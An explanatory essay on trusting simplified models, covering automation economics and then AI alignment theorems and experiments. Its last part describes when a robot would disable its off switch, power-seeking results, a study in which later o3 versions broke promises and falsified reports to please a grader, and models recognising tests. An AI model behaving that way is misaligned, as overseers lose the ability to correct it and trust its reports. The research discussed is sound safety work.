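Falk and Tsoukalas's model has no central bank or government that responds to a slump. The basic income they analyse is a fixed sum, however many people firms dismiss. If a central bank cut interest rates, or a government spent more, by enough to replace the 50 each time, no firm would lose sales, all ten would gain 30, and the trap would disappear. This was Walter Heller's remedy in the 1960s. It works less well when interest rates are already near zero, and it cannot ensure that the people who lost their jobs get the new ones.

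The speed of rehiring matters as much. In the example, with half of wages spent in the industry, the ten firms lose money only if dismissed workers recover less than 40 per cent of their lost income. A worker who is unemployed for eighteen months, Weintraub's estimate for the 1920s, and then earns 20 per cent less than before recovers 56 per cent over five years. The lost spending is then 22, and each firm gains 8 when all ten automate. Over one year the same worker recovers nothing, and the model, which has only one period, gives no basis for choosing between the two spans. When integration costs rise with each task, some excess automation remains unless workers recover all their lost income.

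Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings. These studies follow people who lost their jobs, but sales depend on everyone's income. After AT&T replaced its telephone operators with automatic exchanges, many of the operators did worse, but the next generation of young women was as likely to have jobs as before. The trap is therefore more plausible if AI displaces people much faster than automatic exchanges did. Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for 2030, and only the extreme one has mass unemployment.

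Falk and Tsoukalas also measure gains in monetary terms. They find that better AI leads firms to automate even further beyond the best level, because each firm tries to win customers from the others. But better AI also makes goods cheaper, and they acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain from lower prices.

They propose testing whether profits fall during mass layoffs. Cheaper technology should normally raise profits, so a fall would be hard to explain without something like the trap. They add that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed for the test.

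### What the press and Congress made of it

Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that they were identifying a structural vulnerability "rather than diagnosing an active crisis". The newsletter Savvy Monk said the model described what was "already structurally underway", and the headline of Moguldom's *AI Researchers* said AI "will destroy" consumer demand. Both omitted the "if" that begins the paper's abstract. TechNews' *1.2 億勞工陷失業危機，學者示警* (2026), from Taiwan, cited 120 million workers in its headline but said only that the rush to AI might trigger the trap.

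Others found support for views they already held. Ganz read the paper as Marx's theory that competition forces firms to undermine the system they depend on. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, accepted the tax but wanted to let firms avoid it by sharing their gains, for instance through a four-day week at full pay. Santens, who campaigns for basic income, rejected the paper's conclusion about that policy. Falk and Tsoukalas had cautioned that their conclusion did not apply to every design of basic income.

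A reader on Tax Research UK asked how anyone could tax a company for people it had not employed, and a reply called Falk and Tsoukalas's paper an academic exercise. They think tax authorities could estimate automation from payroll records and audits of firms' purchases, but concede that a country acting alone might push automation abroad.

Members of Congress have proposed several related measures, though the resemblance doesn't show that the paper influenced them:

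- Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a House bill in August against mass unemployment caused by AI.
- Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, described a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process. The revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.
- Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) proposed a trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI.
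- Bramwell (2026), in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, reported a plan for an excise tax on data centres, which would also lose certain tax breaks.

A tax on tokens or data centres is a poor match for the tax in Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Their tax would charge a firm only when AI replaces a person, while a token tax also charges a firm whose staff use AI to do their own jobs better. Spending the revenue on jobs fits the model better, since it restores some of the lost income. Wyden's proposal to withdraw tax breaks is the best supported of these measures, because the case for it requires only that the tax code favour machines over workers, not that layoffs reduce consumer demand.

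## How much weight a simplified model deserves

The models behind the proposed automation taxes, like nearly all the models economists have used to argue about machines, leave out most of what happens in an economy. Economists and philosophers disagree about when we can learn anything about the real world from a model with false assumptions.

### Judging a model by its predictions

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain. For example, the formula for falling bodies assumes there is no air. It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Asking whether the assumption is realistic would not reveal this difference, because it is equally false in both cases.

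Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, agreed that there is no general standard for how realistic an assumption must be, but objected that economists often apply models to new situations, where there are no results to check yet. Someone who ignored air resistance and had only ever dropped balls would predict well until they dropped a feather. A government facing a new kind of machine also has no results to check. A model's past success is a good guide only if it succeeded because its assumptions were close to the truth and they are still close in the new case.

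How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on how far it is from the value at which the model's conclusion changes. In Bessen's model of a single industry, better technology creates jobs if the elasticity of demand is above 1. An estimate of 1.5 can be almost 0.5 too high and still correctly predict job growth. But if the estimate is 1.1 and is 0.2 too high, the model implies that the industry will lose jobs.

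### Caricatures and credible worlds

Economists sometimes build models that distort reality on purpose. Gibbard and Varian compared such models to caricatures, which exaggerate one feature so that people notice it. In Michael Spence's model of education, for example, college teaches nothing useful for work. Spence did not believe this, but assumed it to isolate another reason employers might ask for a degree, which is that the people who get one tend to be good workers anyway.

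Gibbard and Varian proposed testing a simplified model, which they called a caricature, by changing its simplifications and seeing whether the conclusion survives. The claim that a new machine can leave some workers worse off does well on this test, since it holds in Ricardo's farm example, in the task models and in Caselli and Manning's model with several kinds of worker. The claim that the average wage must rise does less well, because the average wage can fall when capital is scarce.

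But the test cannot expose a mistake that all the versions share. The purchasing-power argument and Simon's proof look very different, but both assume that total spending keeps up with output, so their agreement is little evidence of what happens in a slump. The philosopher Russell Dancy, commenting on Gibbard and Varian's paper, added that critics of mainstream economics object to its models because they think the models are fictions, not because the models are selective.

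Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) accepts that models are a kind of fiction and argues that we can learn from them anyway. One of its examples is George Akerlof's model of used cars, in which owners know how good their own cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, yet none are sold. At a price of $6,000, only people who value their cars at less than that will sell. If quality is evenly spread, those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $6,000. The same thing happens at any other price.

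Akerlof did not test his model of the used-car market, and real used cars do sell. Sugden thinks we learn from the model the way we learn about one city from others. Someone who has seen racial segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden treats Akerlof's market as one more place to reason from, if we can believe such a place might exist. He compares this to believing in the characters of a realistic novel. The model's assumptions have to be consistent with each other and with what we know about how people behave.

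Sugden's other example was Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Households on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and sharply divided neighbourhoods emerge even when people would be content in mixed ones. Mäki, a philosopher of economics, replied that this model works by removing other causes, such as zoning and large differences in income. His account is more useful to a policymaker because it lists what to check before applying the model to a real city. Credibility is a weaker guide because it depends on the audience. For example, many Americans in the 1930s found it credible that machines had caused the Depression.

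### When a theorem turns into advice

Dani Rodrik regards economics as a library of models and thinks an economist should choose the one whose critical assumptions fit the case. This is good advice when somebody can check those assumptions in time. Nobody could in the early 1960s, because the vacancy figures that might have settled the dispute between Heller and Killingsworth did not exist, so people could choose the model that suited their politics. Rodrik also told Prospect that economists can become "so enamoured of the math" that they study a model's structure for its own sake.

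Schumpeter used the term "Ricardian vice" for drawing policy straight from a very simple model, a mistake that is easier to make when the model is famous. Nat Dyer told the podcast Pitchfork Economics that much of the case for free trade stems from Ricardo's theory, and that economists like to tell opponents they are arguing with 200 years of economic wisdom. One defence of simple models is that every policy depends on some model, so a minister who refuses to use a stated one will use an unstated one, whose assumptions are harder to criticise.

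*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes how economists avoid that criticism. A theorist builds a "bookshelf model" whose assumptions are not absurd enough to dismiss at once. Other people then cite it as having shown that some conclusion is true. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, its defenders answer that all models are unrealistic, or that the conclusion should stand until somebody disproves it. The model has become a chameleon, passing for a claim about the world though nobody has compared it with the world. Foss (2014) quoted an early version of this account in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*.

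DeAngelo and Stulz (2013), in *Liquid-claim production, risk management, and bank capital structure*, proved that banks should borrow heavily in a model where savers pay extra for safe debt and banks can manage their risks well enough to supply it. Regulators who relied on this result would also be relying on banks' risk management, which failed badly in 2008. *Bank liquidity and equity* (2015) says that economists sometimes present the case for high bank debt as a fine point of theory and sometimes as a policy recommendation. It places DeAngelo and Stulz among the theorists, and says that theorists seldom try to match such models to the real world. Newsletters did something similar to the Layoff Trap when they left out the condition in its main claim.

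Pfleiderer wants economists to compare a model's assumptions with what they already know before applying it. This filter may remove models that become relevant later. A model in which robots can do everything people do would have failed it in 1980, but economists now need one. However, Pfleiderer objects to using such a model as advice, and economists can still keep it on the bookshelf until the facts begin to resemble it.

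Real-world evidence can also mislead when applied to a new setting, a problem the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has studied. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that children learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the state in 1996, and had to hire so many teachers at once that many were not fully qualified. The gains there were much harder to find. Small classes help only if there are enough good teachers and classrooms, which Cartwright calls support factors.

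The American telephone operators are a similar case. The next generation of young women found other work partly because clerical jobs were growing and AT&T automated slowly. Anyone who expects the same after AI has to ask whether those two conditions still hold. Nobody could list every condition that such an outcome depends on, and a government that insisted on a full list would learn nothing from other places. A simple model can help a government choose which few to check first.

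### A procedure for using a theorem

These arguments suggest a way to use a theorem without either trusting or ignoring it. One example is the claim that AI will raise average wages.

1. **State the conditional.** AI raises average wages if firms compete, doubling every input doubles output, machines do not become more expensive, the cost of capital stays the same and everyone finds work at some wage.
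2. **Find the critical assumption.** There are several here, but the constant cost of capital is the most doubtful in the short run, since AI needs a great deal of new equipment.
3. **Vary it.** In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' total income ends up higher than it would be without AI if the supply of capital is unlimited, and lower if capital responds weakly.
4. **Check an intermediate prediction.** If capital is scarce, the cost of borrowing should rise before wages fall. Interest rates have already risen slightly more for firms supplying the AI build-out than for other borrowers, which is a mild sign of scarcity in one part of the economy.
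5. **Choose a policy that survives several models.** A government that doesn't know how fast capital will arrive should prefer measures that help in either case.

People skip the fourth step most often. The final outcome may be ten years away, but a theorem usually implies something about next year too.

### From a proof to a probability

Suppose a valid theorem shows that a new technology will cause mass unemployment if certain assumptions hold. An adviser thinks there is a 0.3 chance that they hold closely enough. If they don't, she thinks there is still a 0.2 chance of mass unemployment for some other reason. The overall probability is

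*0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44*

The proof is perfect, but a reader should still think that mass unemployment is slightly less likely than not. A probability of 0.3 that the theorem's assumptions all hold is not especially harsh. If a theorem needs three independent assumptions and each has a two-thirds chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 0.3.

The theorem may also have added less than it seems. Before she saw the proof, the adviser might have thought there was an even chance that those assumptions led to mass unemployment. Her overall probability would then have been 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.29, so the proof raised it by 0.15.

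That can be enough to change a decision. A precaution that costs $10 billion and would prevent a $30 billion loss is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above one third. The adviser would have rejected it at 0.29 and should accept it at 0.44, even though she still thinks the theorem's assumptions are probably false.

An intermediate check can change her estimate further. Suppose an early sign, such as a fall in hiring, is certain to appear if the assumptions hold and has a 0.4 chance of appearing if they don't. If it appears, the probability that the assumptions hold rises from 0.3 to 0.52, and the probability of mass unemployment rises to 0.61. If it doesn't appear, the assumptions are false and the probability of mass unemployment drops to 0.2, too low to justify the precaution.

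The inputs are judgements, and the answer depends heavily on the 0.2. If that figure could be anything from 0 to 0.5, the answer could be anything from 0.3 to 0.65. When a theorem's assumptions are doubtful, the forecast depends mostly on what happens if they fail, which the theorem does not cover.

### Choosing between policies

The 1960s dispute shows how a policy can work in more than one model. The earlier example has 60 educated workers, 40 others, and enough spending for 94 jobs. A tax cut would pay for two more jobs, and the government could also train one of the less educated workers. The table gives the unemployment rate after each policy.

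| Policy | If demand is weak | If skills are mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6% | 6% |
| Train one worker | 6% | 6% |
| Cut taxes | 4% | 5% |
| Do both | 4% | 4% |

Combining the extra spending with training for one person works in either model. With 61 educated workers, firms can use at least 35 others, so the extra spending creates both jobs. If demand is the only problem, the government has wasted the cost of training one person, but that cost is small, and the government doesn't have to know which model is right.

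The large automation tax in "The Layoff Trap" does badly on the same test, because the best rate in the other models is about 10 per cent or less. A policy that passes can still fail in a model nobody has built yet. Neither model in the table includes a war, and the Vietnam War affected American unemployment within two years of the tax cut.

### "It has never happened before"

People who distrust theorems often prefer the historical record, which is reassuring about jobs. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, concluded that predictions of widespread technological unemployment had mostly been wrong. They found little sign of it during the industrial revolution, when critics of the factories complained more about long hours than about a lack of work. They also argued that historians had exaggerated the role of machines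 in the Luddite riots. The riots began in Nottingham, where workers were more concerned about low pay.

Schneider's later work on hand spinning suggests that they were too optimistic about unemployment. They were less optimistic about pay, and noted that by many estimates wages took longer than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

Two reasons have been offered for why the pessimists about machinery were wrong. The machines of the time could replace only some human abilities, and economists had overlooked new products. The children of displaced handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators, jobs their parents could not have imagined. Forecasters have kept making the same mistake. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years the world would need as little as 2 per cent of its workforce.

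"It has never happened before" is also a model, and its critical assumption is that new machines resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. A similar assumption failed for horses, which stayed in demand through earlier technological change until the internal combustion engine replaced them. Early machines replaced strength and dexterity but, as Mokyr and colleagues pointed out, could not reason, read or make quick decisions. They thought it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different if AI and robotics kept improving. Language models have since learned to draft contracts and write code, which makes the assumption weaker than it was in 2015.

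The record is also short. Suppose there have been five major waves of new machines and none caused lasting mass unemployment. A standard rule, which assumes that all underlying rates were equally likely to begin with, gives a one-in-seven chance that the next wave will. If there is also a 0.3 chance that AI differs from earlier machines in the way that matters, and an even chance of mass unemployment if it does, the overall chance rises to one in four. The record therefore justifies some confidence that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment, but much less than certainty.

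Current figures can mislead in the same way. Neisser warned in 1942 that national unemployment statistics could not show what machines had done. Low unemployment in 2026 also does little to help decide between Korinek's modest and extreme scenarios, which hardly differ until after 2027.

On the LSE's business blog, Mokyr and his coauthors remained sceptical of the more extreme fears, but they expected the transition to be painful for some workers. They noted that modern governments can do more to help than governments could during the industrial revolution, for instance through direct income support.

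### Acting now or adapting later

In July 2026 a large group of economists decided that the uncertainty was itself a reason to act. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a statement that more than 200 people initially signed, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later it had almost 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

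ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes most of the statement's four sentences. According to the signatories, AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and this "could" transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in much less time. They mentioned large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, and called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

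They could sign this without agreeing on a forecast. A month earlier, a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists about AI and jobs found that eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains (beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026)). As the adviser's precaution shows, someone who thinks mass job loss is unlikely can still want to prepare for it.

The main argument for haste is that AI may leave little time to adapt. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades but AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Governments are slow to act, and Congress took until 1968 to raise taxes against the inflation of 1966. In Korinek's extreme scenario, a delay that long could use up most of the time between the first clear signs and mass unemployment.

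Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for a more cautious approach, favouring targeted, adaptive policies over sweeping intervention because AI's effects on workers will be uneven. Much of the evidence supports this. The clearest losses so far are among young people in exposed occupations, and a programme for the whole workforce would spend most of its money on people who have lost nothing. A sweeping policy based on the wrong model would also be hard to undo.

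The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the statement does not specify which policies to adopt, and a government cannot adapt quickly unless it has prepared. Congress could, for example, pass a law now that starts extra income support and training when an agreed measure of job loss crosses a threshold. The programme would never start, and would cost little, if displaced workers soon found new jobs, and otherwise the money would arrive without another vote.

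The effect of such a law would depend heavily on the measure it used. Going by the August 2026 figures from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a threshold based on national unemployment would not have started the programme, while one based on entry-level hiring might already have done so. The hiring threshold would give an earlier warning but would risk a false alarm if firms had simply hired too many junior staff after the pandemic.

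## Simplified models in AI alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including when nobody is checking. They worry mainly about systems more capable than any they can study, so they have relied on simplified models. Two of the field's best-known theorems are about whether such a system would let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if it places no value on its own survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) proves that uncertainty about the goal can remove this incentive. In its model, a robot is considering an action that might help or harm a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait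 for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

*0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4*

If the robot waits and the person never errs, the action goes ahead only when it is good, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds for any numbers, as long as the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Pressing the switch helps the robot because it is evidence that the action would have been a mistake.

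Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

*0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e*

If *e* is more than a third, this is less than 4, so the robot does better by disabling the switch and acting. In the table, the stakes stay the same, but the robot's confidence that the action is good varies.

| Chance the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
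|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The critical assumption is therefore that the person judges well enough, given how confident the robot is. A robot that keeps learning what people want will have less and less reason to defer to them, which is sometimes desirable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

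In the formula above, the person errs equally often whatever is at stake, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. With their formula for errors, the conclusion in the first example reverses when the person blocks the good action about 37 per cent of the time and allows the bad one about 26 per cent of the time, rates not far from a third. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic.

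A wrong list of possible goals does more damage. Suppose a designer overlooks the harmful case, so that the robot is certain the action is worth +10 when it actually has a one-in-five chance of being worth −20. Reasoning correctly from this false belief, the robot acts at once, and the person gets 4 on average instead of the 8 she would have had if it had let her decide. Ryan Carey published this objection in 2017, with examples in which a programmer's error removes a machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left such errors to future work. They also pointed out that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide alone.

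Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess doubt reduces its usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, revised 2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a less reassuring result about machines with fixed goals. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and it is optimal if no other rule serves the goal better.

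Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. A goal gives each of the four outcomes a value. If the values all differ, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of these, and staying on is the best plan in the other 18. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, shutdown would be best for one assignment in a hundred.

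The theorems extend this counting to any environment with the right symmetry. Suppose one choice keeps open a copy of every option another choice offers, plus others, and the machine cares enough about the distant future. Then the choice with more options is at least as good for at least half of the ways of shuffling any goal's values among the outcomes. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In the example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes is worth 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for the single shutdown outcome.

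The result depends on weighting all the shuffled goals equally, but training does not pick goals at random. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books are not, because writers do not pick letters at random. If training reliably produced machines that ranked shutdown first whenever an operator asked for it, it would not matter that 18 of the 24 possible goals favour staying on.

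The simplified models also assume that the machine finds the best plan. Modern AI systems learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how close this comes to optimal behaviour in a game where a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When one in 23 decisions in the earlier training data showed the switch, reinforcement learning closed 83 per cent of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning made the systems even less likely to try the hammer, and they performed worse than before. Optimal behaviour is therefore a fair approximation for some skills, but a trained system may never discover others.

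Turner and colleagues warned in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they had not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power. In later online discussions, Turner objected to people citing the work as evidence about trained systems, and complained that researchers concentrated on optimal policies because they were easy to formalise. In 2022 he argued that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and need not become a system's goal.

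The theorems show that a machine could resist shutdown even if no one had programmed it to value its own survival, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a real system is to resist.

### What researchers have measured

Whether training makes a system aim for reward is partly an empirical question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied "reward-seeking", defined as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader is hard to detect, because it gives the same answers as one that serves the developers.

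The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leaders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones, while in the other's the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies programming tasks and compared the code. They put the preferences in training documents instead of the task instructions because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test.

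The researchers first tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It identified the right authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four main sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

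They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Conflicts that did not involve the grader produced little change. But on two of the four main sets, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed.

In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did.

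| What the documents described | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the two rows grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where a model could finish its task only by falsifying reports.

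These measurements come from one company's training run, and the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One person's attempt during a training course can't overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

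Højmark and colleagues predict that future models will seek reward more. One argument for this concerns how varied the training is. A trick that works on one kind of task earns reward only on that kind, while working out what the grader will reward can earn reward on every kind. Suppose training lasts 10,000 rounds. If the rounds cover ten kinds of task, each specialised trick gets about 1,000 rounds of practice, but if they cover 1,000 kinds, it gets about ten. A strategy that works on every kind can get all 10,000 in both cases.

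*Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, suggests that if training is varied enough, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a formal framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training, and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework makes the related prediction that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. The versions of o3 came from different stages of a single run, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of variety.

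The argument also doesn't single out reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, yet nobody worries about it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motives plausible. Varied training may therefore favour general strategies, but the argument doesn't show which one a model will learn.

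Other work has made predictions that researchers could check within a single project. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *π* of a model's answers and scores *g* standard deviations above the alternatives, its advantage over the average answer is *g(1 − π)*. Training then adds weight to the behaviour in proportion to

*g × π × (1 − π)*

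A behaviour that appears in half of all answers therefore gains weight about 25 times as fast as an equally rewarding one that appears in 1 per cent. The report compared its predictions with 318 training runs and found that a behaviour's starting frequency and reward advantage together predicted its spread better than frequency alone.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested another equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and success. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward if it tends to occur with one that does. The equation accurately tracked features inside a model over 20 steps of training on school mathematics problems. In the model in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the strategies a system has before reinforcement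 learning shape what it learns, so the starting point is a critical assumption.

### Where the comparison with economics holds

Alignment theorems depend on critical assumptions, as economic theorems do, and economists have begun to write alignment theorems themselves. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model a trainer who can correct an agent's behaviour in some situations and hopes the corrections carry over to others. They find that the trainer should over-correct.

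An invented example shows why. Suppose a model overstates its confidence by 4 points on every question, and the trainer can correct it on only half of them. On the other half, its error ends up midway between its original error and the error it was trained to have. If the trainer teaches it to be exactly right, it still overstates by 2 points on the untrained half. If the trainer teaches it to understate by 0.8 points, it overstates by 1.6 points on the untrained half, and the sum of the squared errors on the two halves falls from 4 to 3.2.

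Gao and Wolitzky also ask whether a trainer should want an agent whose preferences change easily, which they link to corrigibility, or openness to correction. Easily changed preferences help if the trainer knows which biases the agent could end up with and full alignment is among the possibilities, but otherwise they can do harm. A developer who remembered only that corrigibility is good would miss these conditions.

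Regulators could make the same mistake with the off-switch game. They might require developers to build systems that are uncertain about their goals, which would give little protection if a system's list of possible goals left out the right one. Similarly, a regulator who took the power-seeking theorems as a forecast might dismiss a training method that did make systems accept shutdown. Pfleiderer warned economists about models that are mistaken for claims about the world in this way.

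### Reruns and first failures

Economists can't rerun the industrial revolution without the power loom, and even Feigenbaum and Gross's telephone study depended on AT&T happening to convert cities at different times. Alignment researchers can train the same model twice and change one thing. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared over 100 sequences of training tasks and observed the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Being able to run such experiments makes a theorem's short-run implications much easier to check in alignment than in economics, where people often skip that step when they weigh models.

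Reruns have limits, though. Researchers can repeat small experiments far more often than the largest training runs, and a bigger model may not behave like a smaller one. Apollo Research wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it now prioritises studying training trends over testing current models, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Models may also notice that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues found some that recognised a reward-seeking test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

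The bigger difference is that people may not get the chance to learn from a failed theory in AI alignment. The handloom weavers suffered for decades, but later governments could learn from what had happened to them. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) considers situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue, meaning that people could not stop it. Developers can first train and test the system where failure is harmless, but they then have to rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where failure is dangerous. If it doesn't, the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself.

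Suppose a system passes 1,000 harmless tests. The rule that gave a one-in-seven chance of mass unemployment after five harmless waves of machines now gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the system fails the next test. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the system behaves differently when it could get away with it, and an even chance that it then does serious harm, the risk in a dangerous situation is about 5 per cent, and further harmless tests would barely reduce it. Researchers can plant a goal in a model and see whether their method finds it, as Højmark and colleagues did, but that can't show whether the method would find an unplanted goal in a system able to hide it.
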